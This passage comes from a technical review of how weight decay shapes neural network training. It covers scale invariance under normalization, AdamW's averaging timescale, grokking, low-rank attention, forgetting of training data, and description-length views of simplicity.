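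The match gets worse under some conditions. Removing QK-Norm, which normalizes attention's query and key vectors, increased the average gap from 0.0023 to 0.0052 in the 124-million-parameter model. Holding the gains constant as well increased it to 0.0184, which is more than the difference between random seeds. The gains are the factors, normally learned, by which normalization layers multiply their outputs. Making the learning rate and norm oscillate faster had a smaller effect. The gap was 0.0028 with two oscillations during training and 0.0075 with 32.

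The result for gains is surprising because fixing them makes the network more scale invariant. Scale invariance alone therefore can't explain the close match. Liu and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network compensate for changes in the norm, but need time to adjust. If they are right, decay may constrain the function even less than expected from the architecture, since learned gains can undo some of the shrinkage.

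### Where scale still matters in a transformer

*An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) calls exact scale invariance a "strong idealisation" for real transformers. The main reason is the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model carries from block to block. Each block computes its contribution from a normalized copy of the stream and adds it to the original:

h_next = h + F(Norm(h); W)

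The normalization comes before the weights W, so it does not fix the size of the block's output. Halving W makes the block contribute less relative to the rest of the residual stream. Attention applies the value and output matrices in sequence, so halving both reduces its contribution to a quarter. Halving the token embeddings reduces their influence relative to what later blocks add. Halving the unembedding matrix halves the logits and makes the predictions less confident.

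Some of these changes cancel when they occur together. In a model without biases and with a separate output matrix, halving the embeddings and the last matrix of every block halves the whole residual stream, and the next normalization layer removes the difference. Shrinking the stream uniformly therefore has no effect, but decay can still change the relative sizes of the contributions to it.

Weight decay may also constrain a network through the gains of its normalization layers. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization*, identify weight decay on gains and biases as valuable regularization in image networks. Van Laarhoven expected decaying the gains to have an effect only in the last layer, because later normalization cancels the other gains in networks with ReLU units. Kosson and colleagues note that decay is commonly applied only to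 weight matrices, which leaves out the gains.

Normalization layers can weaken the effect of the weight norm on grokking. Truong and colleagues had shown that small networks can grok while their norm is held fixed. They also compared small attention models with and without LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean before rescaling. Without LayerNorm, models grokked in a median of 718 steps when their norm was 15% below its usual value at grokking, and in 73,966 steps when it was 15% above. With LayerNorm, fixing the norm of any one group of weights changed the grokking time by at most about a factor of two. The total norm at grokking also varied with the size of the training set, but the norm of the output matrix, which sets the size of the logits, was nearly constant.

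The effective learning rate can't explain all of this in networks without normalization. In a plain feed-forward network, Truong and colleagues found that raising the fixed norm by about half made grokking 19 times slower, but raising the learning rate eightfold made it only 1.7 to 3.2 times faster. If only the ratio of learning rate to norm mattered, the learning rate should have had the larger effect. The norm changes the function these networks compute, so premise 3 holds for them.

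Weight decay may contribute to grokking partly by limiting the scale of a network's outputs. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) rescaled a transformer's residual stream to length 1 at every stage and normalized its output weights, which kept all logits between −10 and 10. With these limits on scale, the network no longer needed weight decay to learn addition modulo 113. It took about 2,400 passes with λ = 1 and 2,480 with λ = 0, compared with about 54,000 for ordinary networks with LayerNorm.

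The same constraint kept all ten networks from generalizing on the table of permutations, although eight of ten LayerNorm networks learned it. So a limit on scale can help with one rule and hinder another. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) also found that rescaling to length 1 led to grokking without weight decay in all ten runs, compared with none for LayerNorm, RMSNorm or no normalization. But changing the normalization also changed the size of the activations entering the output layer, so it's unclear which of the two made the difference.

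### What equal loss can hide

Liu and colleagues caution that models with matching loss curves may still differ in their parameters, internal representations and performance on other tasks. Average loss barely changes when a behavior affects few tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand belongs to a passage that the model could memorize, and weight decay raises the loss on those tokens by 1. The average loss rises by only 0.001, less than the typical gap between matched runs.

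Grokking is an extreme case, since a network can have almost the same training loss whether it has memorized its examples or uses a rule. Comparing training losses is somewhat more informative for language models that train on new text at every step, because a large difference in generalization would also affect the training loss.

A network can keep changing internally after it already generalizes. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) measured how much of the eventual simplification of a small transformer's embedding was complete when the network grokked. Adding LayerNorm, with no other change, lowered that share from 87% to 25%, so networks with similar accuracy can have quite different internal states.

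### Circuits that share a fixed norm

A defender of premise 3 could reply that normalization fixes only a layer's total norm, which the circuits inside it still have to share, as in the grokking experiments with a fixed total norm. In the two-neuron layer, the weights 3 and 4 account for 36% and 64% of the squared norm. RMSNorm makes the squares of the two outputs add up to 2 for any weights, so one output can grow only if the other shrinks. Kosson and colleagues describe the same trade-off between neurons under LayerNorm. If the first neuron helps compute a rule and the second helps store memorized answers, training can lower the loss by giving more of the norm to whichever produces more useful output for its share.

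This is a good reason to think that efficiency still matters in normalized networks, but it doesn't give weight decay a special role. Decay multiplies both weights by the same factor, so their shares stay at 36% and 64%. Only the gradient changes the shares, and it would do so even with λ = 0.

When outputs are normalized, a circuit that no longer receives any gradient can lose its influence without decay. Suppose the memorizing weight receives no gradient. With decay, it halves over some period, while the gradient keeps the rule's weight constant. Without decay, the memorizing weight would stay the same, but the rule's weight could double. The ratio between the weights, and therefore the normalized outputs, would be the same in both cases.

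The run without decay needs ever larger steps to achieve this, and the rising learning rate in Li and Arora's theorem provides them. With that learning rate, the competition between circuits in a fully scale-invariant network trained by stochastic gradient descent has the same course and outcome with or without decay. At a constant learning rate, removing decay slows the competition as the weights grow. Decay could therefore affect which circuit dominates when training ends, but only by changing how quickly the shares shift. The theorem doesn't cover AdamW, where the evidence is that the loss curves match closely but not exactly.

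### Premise 3 in language models

Premise 3 holds for networks without normalization, which supplied much of the evidence from grokking, but only partly for language models. In a language model, decay can directly constrain the size of the logits and the balance between the embeddings and the blocks, but in scale-invariant layers it acts through the effective learning rate. The loss-matching experiments make it likely that this indirect effect accounts for most of decay's effect on training loss, at least in models of up to a billion parameters.

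A larger λ is therefore weak evidence that a language model was under stronger pressure to compress, because λ alone does not determine the effective learning rate. Two models with different values of λ may have had nearly the same effective rate. If decay does favor general circuits in normalized layers, a suitable learning-rate schedule should produce much the same effect without decay.

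## How long weight decay acts in language model pretraining

Language models usually train with a weight decay of λ = 0.1 and a peak learning rate of a few ten-thousandths. At a learning rate of 0.0003, decay shrinks the weights by 0.003% per step, compared with 0.1% in a grokking run with λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001. But pretraining takes far more steps, which more than makes up for the weaker decay in most runs with published settings. Premise 4 of the argument requires decay to act for long enough, against weak enough gradients, and the gradients are a bigger problem for it than the duration.

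### Weights as an average of past updates

A moving average replaces a small fraction α of its current value with each new number. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, pointed out that AdamW's weights are a moving average of this kind. If u_t is Adam's normalized gradient for one weight at step t, the update is

w_t = (1 − ηλ) w_{t−1} + ηλ q_t, with q_t = −u_t/λ

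The product ηλ plays the role of α. An update made s steps ago counts in proportion to e^(−ηλs), so the average covers roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, this weight decay timescale is about 33,000 steps. An update of that age counts 37% as much as a new one, and one from 100,000 steps ago counts 5% as much. The starting weights fade at the same rate.

The formula treats the updates as given, although each one depends on the weights at that time, and therefore on earlier updates. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, acknowledge this limitation but find the formula useful for predicting how training behaves. An early update can still matter after its direct contribution has faded, because it influenced later updates.

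Wang and Aitchison also proved a theorem about scale-invariant networks. Suppose one run starts with weights twice as large as another's and uses twice the learning rate, half the decay coefficient and half of Adam's small constant ε. Adam normalizes the gradients, so the first run's steps are also twice as long, and decay shrinks both sets of weights by the same fraction because ηλ is the same. The first run's weights stay exactly twice as large, and because the networks are scale-invariant, they give the same outputs throughout training.

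Training in a fully scale-invariant network depends only on ηλ at each step and on the size of the first step relative to the starting weights. The influence of the starting weights should fade, leaving ηλ as the main setting. This is an approximation for real transformers, which are only partly scale invariant.

### The timescale as a fraction of training

A run on D tokens with B tokens per batch takes D/B steps. As a fraction of training, the timescale is

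τ = B/(ηλD)

A training run on 100 billion tokens with batches of half a million tokens takes 200,000 steps, so a timescale of 33,000 steps corresponds to τ = 0.17.

Wang and Aitchison expected the best timescale to stay constant when measured in passes through the data. They trained two image networks on subsets of ImageNet with 80 to about 1,280 images per class. The best λ fell sharply as the dataset grew, while the best timescale changed little. The results were similar for a 124-million-parameter language model trained for about four passes through its text.

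Language models trained on a single pass follow a different rule. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma and colleagues trained about 400 models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. The timescale that gave the lowest loss closely followed a power law in the number of tokens per parameter, D/N:

best τ ≈ 1.08 × (D/N)^(−0.53)

The formula from Bergsma and colleagues gives a best τ of 0.22 at 20 tokens per parameter, 0.05 at 320 and 0.025 at 1,280. They describe the best τ as falling from about 1 at one token per parameter to 0.01 at 1,000, but their formula gives nearly 0.03 there. The value at one token per parameter is an extrapolation.

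Under this law, a longer run should average over more updates, but a smaller share of the total. If a model trains on 100 times as much data with the same learning rate and batch size, the best τ falls by a factor of about 11, so the best timescale in steps grows about ninefold and the best λ falls to about a ninth. Decay still shrinks an unsupported weight much more over the whole run than in the shorter run, so a small λ in a long run doesn't mean that decay had little effect.

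The best λ also grows in proportion to the batch size, up to fairly large batches, because larger batches mean fewer steps. But the loss is not very sensitive to the choice of λ. For a model with 111 million parameters trained on 200 tokens per parameter, tuning λ lowered the loss only from 2.810 to 2.805.

*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains the choice of τ as a trade-off between speed and noise. With a short timescale, the starting weights lose their influence quickly, but the weights average over fewer updates and are noisier. A longer timescale slows early progress but averages out more of the noise. In models with 610 million parameters, changes to the learning rate, weight decay or batch size that had the same effect on τ also had the same effect on the shape of the loss curve. This account explains why some decay lowers the loss without assuming a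 preference for simple functions, so the lower loss is not evidence of such a preference.

### Which training data the final weights reflect

If old updates fade, a trained model should fit the text it saw early less well than the text it saw later. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness tested this in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) by measuring finished models' loss on their training batches, in the order the models had seen them. The loss on early batches was about as high as on unseen text. It was lowest on batches from a later part of training, and a shorter timescale moved this low point closer to the end of training.

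When the learning rate changes during training, the contribution of update i to the final weights is

c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_{i+1}λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

where T is the last step. An update contributes little if the learning rate was low when it occurred, or if a lot of decay followed. Bergsma and colleagues use this to explain why Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, gained nothing on a set of school mathematics problems from extra training on similar problems at the end. That phase lasted about three steps, at a learning rate that was already close to zero.

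Early data also fade for reasons other than decay. As λ approached zero, the curves approached the one for plain Adam, which still fitted some parts of its training data better than others. Bergsma and colleagues attribute part of the fading to changes in the rest of the network, which make old updates less useful. In models with 610 million parameters trained on 80 tokens per parameter, the total reduction in loss on training batches was fairly constant across timescales. Stronger decay produced a larger reduction on fewer batches.

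This is some evidence against the idea that weight decay gradually clears memorized text out of a language model during pretraining. Weight decay seems to affect which data the model fits especially well more than how much the model retains in total. The evidence is indirect, though, because the average loss on a batch doesn't show whether the model can reproduce a particular passage.

### Decay that weakens during training

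In standard AdamW, the decay coefficient λ stays constant while the learning rate falls. Several recent methods reduce λ as well. Apte multiplies it by the ratio of the current learning rate η to the peak rate η_max, so each step shrinks the weights by a fraction η²λ/η_max. When the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak, this fraction has fallen to a hundredth of its peak value, compared with a tenth in standard AdamW.

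Apte tested this with Muon on mixture-of-experts models with 72 to 932 million parameters, at about 600 tokens per active parameter. The largest model took 264,000 steps to reach the final loss that the constant-λ run reached in 374,000, about 30% fewer. Apte notes that Defazio had introduced the same rule earlier for a different reason, to counteract the growth of gradients late in training.

The gain may come from a lower effective learning rate at the end of training. In the balance Kosson and colleagues calculated for AdamW, the weight norm is proportional to √(η/λ). If λ is constant, a tenfold drop in the learning rate eventually shrinks the norm by a factor of 3.2, so the ratio of learning rate to norm also falls only 3.2-fold. If λ falls in proportion to the learning rate, the norm stays constant and the ratio falls the full tenfold, which removes more noise. Consistent with this,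 Apte observed that the norm shrank steadily under constant λ and stayed roughly constant under the new rule.

The run with constant λ may also have had too much decay. With λ = 0.1, a peak learning rate of 0.0048 and 374,000 steps, τ was about 0.006. The power law for AdamW would put the optimal τ at roughly 0.04 to 0.06, depending on whether it is applied to the active parameters or all of them. The law may not hold for Muon, but the difference is large enough to justify a comparison with a tuned constant λ.

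In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) reduce weight decay in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far. For example, if each step shrinks the weights by a fraction 4/t, the weights average updates over roughly the last quarter of training up to that point. They argue that the useful signal in language is spread over ever longer stretches of training, so a fixed timescale discards too much of it. In models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, this change alone improved some optimizers by about 10% compared with constant decay.

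Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that a version of Muon with decay on all parameters clearly outperformed basic Muon at 124, 210 and 720 million parameters. The successful schedules keep decay strong early on and weaken it near the end, rather than omitting it altogether. This is not what one would expect if decay improved models mainly by removing memorizing circuits after the network had learned a better rule, because late decay would then be especially valuable.

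### Total decay in grokking and in pretraining

To compare runs of different lengths, one can add up the decay over all their steps. A weight that receives no gradient ends training at e^(−A) times its original size, where

A = λ × (sum of the learning rates at every step)

At a constant learning rate, A is ηλ times the number of steps. In the sweep by Truong and colleagues, networks with λ = 1 and η = 0.001 grokked after 2,100 steps on average, so A was 2.1. With λ = 0.1 they needed 12,700 steps, so A was 1.3. A was also about 2 for the two-layer network that Lyu and colleagues trained by plain gradient descent.

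For pretraining, the total would be 1/τ if the learning rate stayed at its peak, but the learning rate schedule lowers it. In *Power Lines*, the learning rate rose linearly from zero and then fell linearly back to zero, so its average was half the peak. *Scaling with Collapse* lists τ values of 0.07 and 0.13 for models in Meta's Llama 2 family (2023). The table is based on the assumption that their learning rate, like that of Apte's largest model, fell smoothly to a tenth of its peak, averaging about 55% of the peak.

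| Run | Total at peak learning rate | Total after correction (A) | What remains of a weight without gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking, λ = 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 28% |
| Grokking, λ = 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 12% |
| Best τ at 20 tokens per parameter | 4.5 | 2.2 | 11% |
| Llama 2, τ = 0.13 | 7.7 | 4.2 | 1.5% |
| Llama 2, τ = 0.07 | 14 | 7.9 | 0.04% |
| Apte's largest model, constant λ | 180 | about 100 | practically nothing |

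The pretraining totals are at least as large as the grokking totals. If weight decay fails to do in language models what it does in grokking, a shortage of time is therefore probably not the main reason. This conclusion is an inference from the studies' settings and does not appear in any of them.

The totals are only a rough guide to how far the norm falls, because gradients also affect it. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) found that the squared norm of one-layer transformers fell at about a quarter of the rate that decay alone would produce, compared with about 70% in their earlier sweep. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) instead fits the fall with a factor that speeds decay up by about 8 to 19 times, depending on the random seed. No single conversion from total decay to grokking time seems to hold across these setups.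 Still, the pretraining totals are far too large for lack of time to be the obvious obstacle.

### The gradients that oppose decay

The clearest difference between grokking and language model pretraining is in the training loss. A grokking network sees the same examples repeatedly until it predicts them almost perfectly, and the loss gradient nearly vanishes. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong and colleagues measured a gradient of about 0.05 when the network had just memorized its data, while one step of decay moved the weights by about 0.1. Plain gradient descent would multiply that gradient by the learning rate, which was at most 0.002 in their experiments, so decay would move the weights at least a thousand times as far as the loss gradient would.

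AdamW makes the contrast less extreme, because its normalized updates stay sizable even when the gradients are small. Decay still made a large difference in these networks. All three ordinary runs grokked, but none did in the six runs where Truong and colleagues switched off decay or froze the norm at the moment of memorization. The frozen norm was about five times the norm after grokking. In other experiments, a high fixed norm slowed grokking sharply, so the runs with a frozen norm might have generalized eventually.

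A language model on its first pass through the data never reaches this stage. The 3.3-billion-parameter models in *Power Lines* ended with a loss of about 2.17, which corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the correct token, so each new batch still produces a substantial gradient. These gradients could cancel on average at a minimum of the loss, but large runs usually stop well before reaching one. The Llama 2 developers, whom Bergsma and colleagues quote, reported that their loss curves "did not show any sign of saturation".

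Decay also pulls weights toward zero less strongly at each step. At the squared norm that Truong and colleagues measured after memorization with λ = 1, a network with about 220,000 weights has a typical weight of 0.11, and AdamW's normalized updates must push that weight away from zero by 0.11 on average to maintain its size. For a language model with λ = 0.1 and typical weights of 0.04, the average push only needs to be 0.004. A circuit in the language model can therefore survive on a gradient signal nearly 30 times weaker relative to Adam's updates, whose size is set by noise. Training for more steps doesn't change this, because a weight can keep its size for as long as the updates offset decay.

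Premise 4 therefore holds only in part. Decay has enough time to shrink weights that no gradient maintains, which may include those that store a passage the model saw once, early in training. It is much less likely to remove a memorizing circuit that still lowers the loss on new text, such as one that stores a common phrase or a frequently mentioned fact. Circuits could still compete as they do in grokking on tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty, because the gradients from those tokens almost vanish. If one circuit applies a rule and another stores the answers, and both predict these tokens, decay could favor the more efficient circuit even while the average loss stays high.

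## What stronger weight decay changes inside language models

At the usual λ = 0.1, a circuit in a language model can persist with a very weak gradient signal, so a much larger λ might change what the model retains. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with different values of λ and then fine-tuned them (trained them further on a narrower task). Plasticity is a model's ability to learn from this further training.

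### Results before and after fine-tuning

The models came from the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 families, and each was trained in a single pass through its text. Han and colleagues then fine-tuned them on six datasets of step-by-step reasoning, five of language understanding and common sense, and one for avoiding harmful answers. The last column gives the λ with the best average result on the reasoning tasks.

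| Model | Tokens per parameter | Values of λ in pretraining | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | ten, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | ten, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 0, 0.1, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | eleven, from 0 to 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

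The best λ for pretraining loss is well above 0.1 at 20 tokens per parameter, partly because these runs were short. The timescale law from *Power Lines* would give about 0.8 for the OLMo-2 model, close to the 0.6 that Han and colleagues found. The law doesn't explain why even stronger decay gave better results after fine-tuning.

The last row shows the clearest conflict between the two goals. As λ rose from 0.1 to 0.3 to 1.0, pretraining loss rose from 2.6088 to 2.6208 to 2.7064, and average accuracy on five standard benchmarks before fine-tuning fell from 61% to 60% to 56%. After fine-tuning, however, both models with stronger decay did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks than the λ = 0.1 model. Han and colleagues took the λ = 0.1 model from an earlier study, so the runs may differ in more than λ. But they trained all the OLMo-2 models at 20 tokens per parameter themselves, and the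 best λ after fine-tuning was again higher than the best λ for loss.

### Linear probes and the training gap

Han and colleagues looked for an explanation in three internal measurements. The first used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations, here to distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones and to sort news articles into four topics. In all five groups of models, the probes were generally more accurate when λ was larger. At 20 tokens per parameter, this could just mean the models were better overall, since moderately strong decay also lowered their loss. At 140 tokens per parameter, the probes improved while the loss got worse, which makes that explanation less likely.

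The second was the gap between a finished model's average loss on new text and on its training text. In the OLMo-2 models at 20 tokens per parameter, this gap shrank steadily as λ rose, so the models retained less that was specific to their training text. This seems to conflict with Bergsma and colleagues' earlier finding that the total loss reduction on training batches hardly depended on the weight decay timescale. The two studies used different models and settings, and it's unclear which result is more typical.

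The third measurement was the rank of the attention matrices. All three changed together as λ changed, so Han and colleagues describe them as correlations that might explain the better fine-tuning results.

### Why weight decay favors low rank in attention

An attention layer computes how much one token draws on another by comparing a query with a key. The query of token x is W_Q x, the key of token y is W_K y, and their dot product is yᵀW_KᵀW_Q x. In the basic design, only the product W_KᵀW_Q affects this score. The rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values. An n-by-n matrix of rank r takes about 2nr numbers to store instead of n², so a low-rank matrix has a shorter description.

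Weight decay penalizes the two matrices separately. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, show that this amounts to penalizing the sum of the singular values of their product:

1. Start with two numbers a and b whose product is s. The penalty is (λ/2)(a² + b²). If s is 4, the factors 2 and 2 cost 4λ, while 1 and 4 cost 8.5λ. The cheapest choice always has factors of equal size and costs λ|s|.
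2. For matrices, let W = ABᵀ have the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, with singular values s_i. Then
 Σ s_i = Tr(UᵀABᵀV) ≤ ‖A‖‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)
 The two ends are equal when AᵀA = BᵀB, which is the matrix version of factors of equal size.
3. Training brings this balance about. In gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the loss changes AᵀA and BᵀB by the same amount, so only decay affects their difference, which shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt). The penalty then becomes λ Σ s_i, often long before training has converged.

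A penalty on the sum of the singular values pulls each one down with the same force λ, however small it is. With a single matrix, the penalty is on their squares, so the pull on a singular value s is λs, which fades as s approaches zero. Kobayashi and colleagues solved a simple linear model that shows the effect. If the model multiplies two matrices, a singular value that would be s without decay becomes s − λ, or zero if λ is larger than s. With one matrix, it becomes s/(1 + λ). The table shows the difference for λ = 0.4.

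| Without decay | Product of two matrices | Single matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.14 |

The derivation is for an L2 penalty, and Kobayashi and colleagues extend it to AdamW only under simplifying assumptions. But they found that the query and key matrices of Llama 2 7B are close to balanced, so weight decay seems to act as a penalty on the sum of the singular values in that model. This finding doesn't establish whether the penalty is strong enough to eliminate many of them.

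### Attention rank at the default setting

Both studies measured rank as the share of singular values, starting from the largest, needed to reach 95% of their sum. In models with 125 million parameters, Kobayashi and colleagues found that λ = 0.1 already lowered the rank noticeably. But in Han and colleagues' larger OLMo-2 models, trained at 20 tokens per parameter, the attention matrices stayed nearly full rank at λ = 0.1. At λ = 1.0, the rank of the query-key product was roughly half as large.

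Training for much longer at the default setting doesn't have the same effect. Han and colleagues also examined the public OLMo-2 1B model, which trained for about 1.9 million steps with λ = 0.1. Its total decay was more than ten times that of their λ = 1.0 run, yet its attention matrices were nearly full rank. This would be expected if a singular value survives as long as the gradient offsets the pull of weight decay at each step. So the most direct way for weight decay to compress a language model has little effect at the setting most published training runs use.

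The theory also doesn't predict which matrices lose rank. Attention multiplies two other matrices, value and projection, which determine what information one token passes to another. The derivation fits their product best, because only a weighted average over tokens comes between them. OLMo 2, by contrast, normalizes its queries and keys before comparing them (Nakatsuka and Kubo, 2026, *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*), so the score no longer depends only on the query-key product. Yet the value-projection product was still close to full rank at λ = 1.0. In the Llama-2 models, its rank was stable up to that point and then collapsed, along with the models' performance.

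Two experiments suggest that attention and feed-forward matrices can lose much of their rank with only a modest drop in performance, but neither shows that lower rank improves a model. Kobayashi and colleagues varied λ separately for attention and for the feed-forward layers. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.25 in the feed-forward layers lowered perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 11.67 to 11.52. Raising it in attention as well brought perplexity back up to 11.58. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) used a form of decay designed to produce low rank. It reduced the average effective rank of a 257-million-parameter model by a factor of 2.17, while the model's loss rose by 1.10%.

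### Forgetting training examples

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, tested more directly whether weight decay removes memorized text. They inserted benchmark questions into the training text of a 124-million-parameter model, some of them 144 times, and compared its accuracy on these questions with its accuracy on unseen ones. After training on another 12.5 billion tokens of new text, the difference had disappeared. When the model instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, some of the difference remained.

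Bordt and colleagues then continued training from the same contaminated model with four values of λ. Forgetting took tens of thousands of steps at λ = 0.1 and about a hundred at the largest λ. In every case the model forgot faster than decay alone shrinks old updates, and it also forgot without any decay. New training evidently overwrites old examples, and weight decay speeds this up.

A similar test on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-7B suggests that forgetting also matters at larger scales. Inserting the questions four times raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. Bordt and colleagues could only estimate forgetting over full training runs from the decay factors. They estimated that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and that Llama 3 405B, if it was trained with λ = 0.1, had probably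 forgotten the first 10%.

Models best retained the questions that were spread evenly through training. This fits the view that weight decay mainly removes what later gradients don't sustain, because a passage produces a new gradient each time it recurs. Bordt and colleagues studied only benchmark questions, and they warn that models may forget random strings or personal details differently.

### The best decay for repeated data

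When a model trains on the same text many times, each pass renews the gradient from every example, and much stronger decay is useful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the best λ was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. The models all trained on the same 200 million tokens, and the learning rate and number of passes were tuned along with λ. With λ fixed at 0.1, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, but with tuned decay, loss kept falling as models grew.

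The best weight decay strength, λ, fell with more text but stayed near 0.8 when text and parameters grew in proportion, so it seems to depend on how much room a model has to memorize its data. At the settings in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the weight decay timescale at the peak learning rate works out to between a quarter and half of one pass through the data. An update therefore loses most of its direct contribution to the weights before the model sees the same text again.

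Other studies found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens in total. With ten passes over a smaller dataset, doubling λ from 0.0316 raised the average benchmark score from 0.489 to 0.523, and tripling it gave 0.513. With a single pass, the original λ was best. The study recommends increasing λ with roughly the square root of the number of passes, but the doubled value was the best of the three it tried for two, five and ten passes.

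In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), a weight decay of λ = 1.0 gave a lower loss than 0.1 on repeated data when the compute budget was large enough, but a higher loss in single-pass training at every budget. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that batch size also affects the best loss a model can reach on repeated data, so earlier comparisons that didn't tune batch size may have missed the best settings.

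### Whether the effective learning rate explains these effects

Matching the effective learning rate reproduces the loss curve of a run with a different weight decay λ, but Liu and colleagues limit their claim to loss. Nobody appears to have tested whether the changes in fine-tuning results, attention rank or forgetting would remain when the effective learning rates are matched.

Han and colleagues came closest to separating the two explanations, with a pretraining sweep of three values of λ and three learning rates. At each learning rate, models pretrained with stronger decay did better after fine-tuning. But in the balance that Kosson and colleagues calculated, the effective learning rate grows with √(ηλ). Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 increases it about 3.2-fold, whereas going from the lowest to the highest learning rate in the sweep only doubles it. By this rough estimate, every run with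 λ = 0.1 had a lower effective learning rate than every run with stronger decay, so the sweep can't separate the two explanations.

The effective learning rate during fine-tuning can also make models look less plastic than they are. Nakatsuka and Kubo replaced the token embeddings of public OLMo 2 checkpoints and measured how well each checkpoint learned new ones. Older checkpoints learned more slowly at a fixed learning rate, partly because their original embeddings, which OLMo 2 exempts from weight decay, had kept growing. When they matched the step size to the embeddings and gave the new embeddings the same statistics as the old ones, the older checkpoints did slightly better.

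Step size during fine-tuning probably doesn't explain the results of Han and colleagues. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on two datasets, varying the learning rate sixfold and also changing the batch size and weight decay. Models pretrained with stronger decay still did better when each model used its own best settings. This comparison controls reasonably well for step size during fine-tuning, but not for the effective learning rate during pretraining.

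In OLMo 2, normalization cancels the overall scale of the query and key matrices. A matched experiment might therefore show that a suitable learning-rate schedule lowers attention rank, the rank of their product, about as much as weight decay does. In a model without that normalization, decay also penalizes the product itself, so some of the reduction might depend on decay. Han and colleagues found that, at λ = 0.1, attention rank was generally lower in their run at 140 tokens per parameter than in either the shorter run or the much longer public one. They suspect this was because the learning rate in the 140-tokens-per-parameter run stayed constant for most of training instead of falling gradually.

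## Flat minima, gradient noise and description length

A network's description can be short because its matrices have low rank, or because its weights need little precision. If a network works equally well with a weight anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, one decimal place is enough to describe that weight. If only values between 0.5136 and 0.5138 work, the description needs four. A solution is flat if its loss stays low when the weights change a little, and sharp if it doesn't. Gradient noise, the randomness from computing each gradient on a small batch of examples, may push training toward flat solutions even without weight decay.

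### The cost of one weight

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, applied the minimum description length principle to neural networks. Under this principle, the best model minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and its errors on the data. They imagine a sender who knows the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits the weights and then a correction for each output. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* that a model that only stores the answers in a table saves nothing, because the table takes as many bits to send as the answers themselves.

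The sender and receiver agree in advance on a probability distribution for the weights, called the prior, and give likely values short codes. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian (a bell curve) of fixed width around zero, and every weight has the same precision. The code length of a weight is then a constant plus a multiple of its square, so minimizing the total description length amounts to training with an L2 penalty. Hinton and van Camp therefore saw weight decay as a crude version of their method, but they called its equal precision for all weights "a terrible waste of bits".

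They instead gave each weight its own precision σ, so that the network has to work for values scattered around w with standard deviation σ. If the prior has width s, the cost in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits) is

cost = ½[w²/s² + σ²/s² − 1 − ln(σ²/s²)]

Weights that need little precision add few bits to the description length because the sender can pick their exact values at random within the tolerance. The random bits used to pick them can carry another message, which the receiver recovers by rerunning the training, so those bits don't count toward the total.

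The table gives the description length per weight under three priors. The last column uses a prior whose width is fitted to a large group of weights that all have the listed size and precision.

| Size w | Precision σ | s = 1 | s = 0.1 | Fitted s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.93 | 12.5 | 1.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.81 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 22.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 2.53 | 3.4 | 1.63 |

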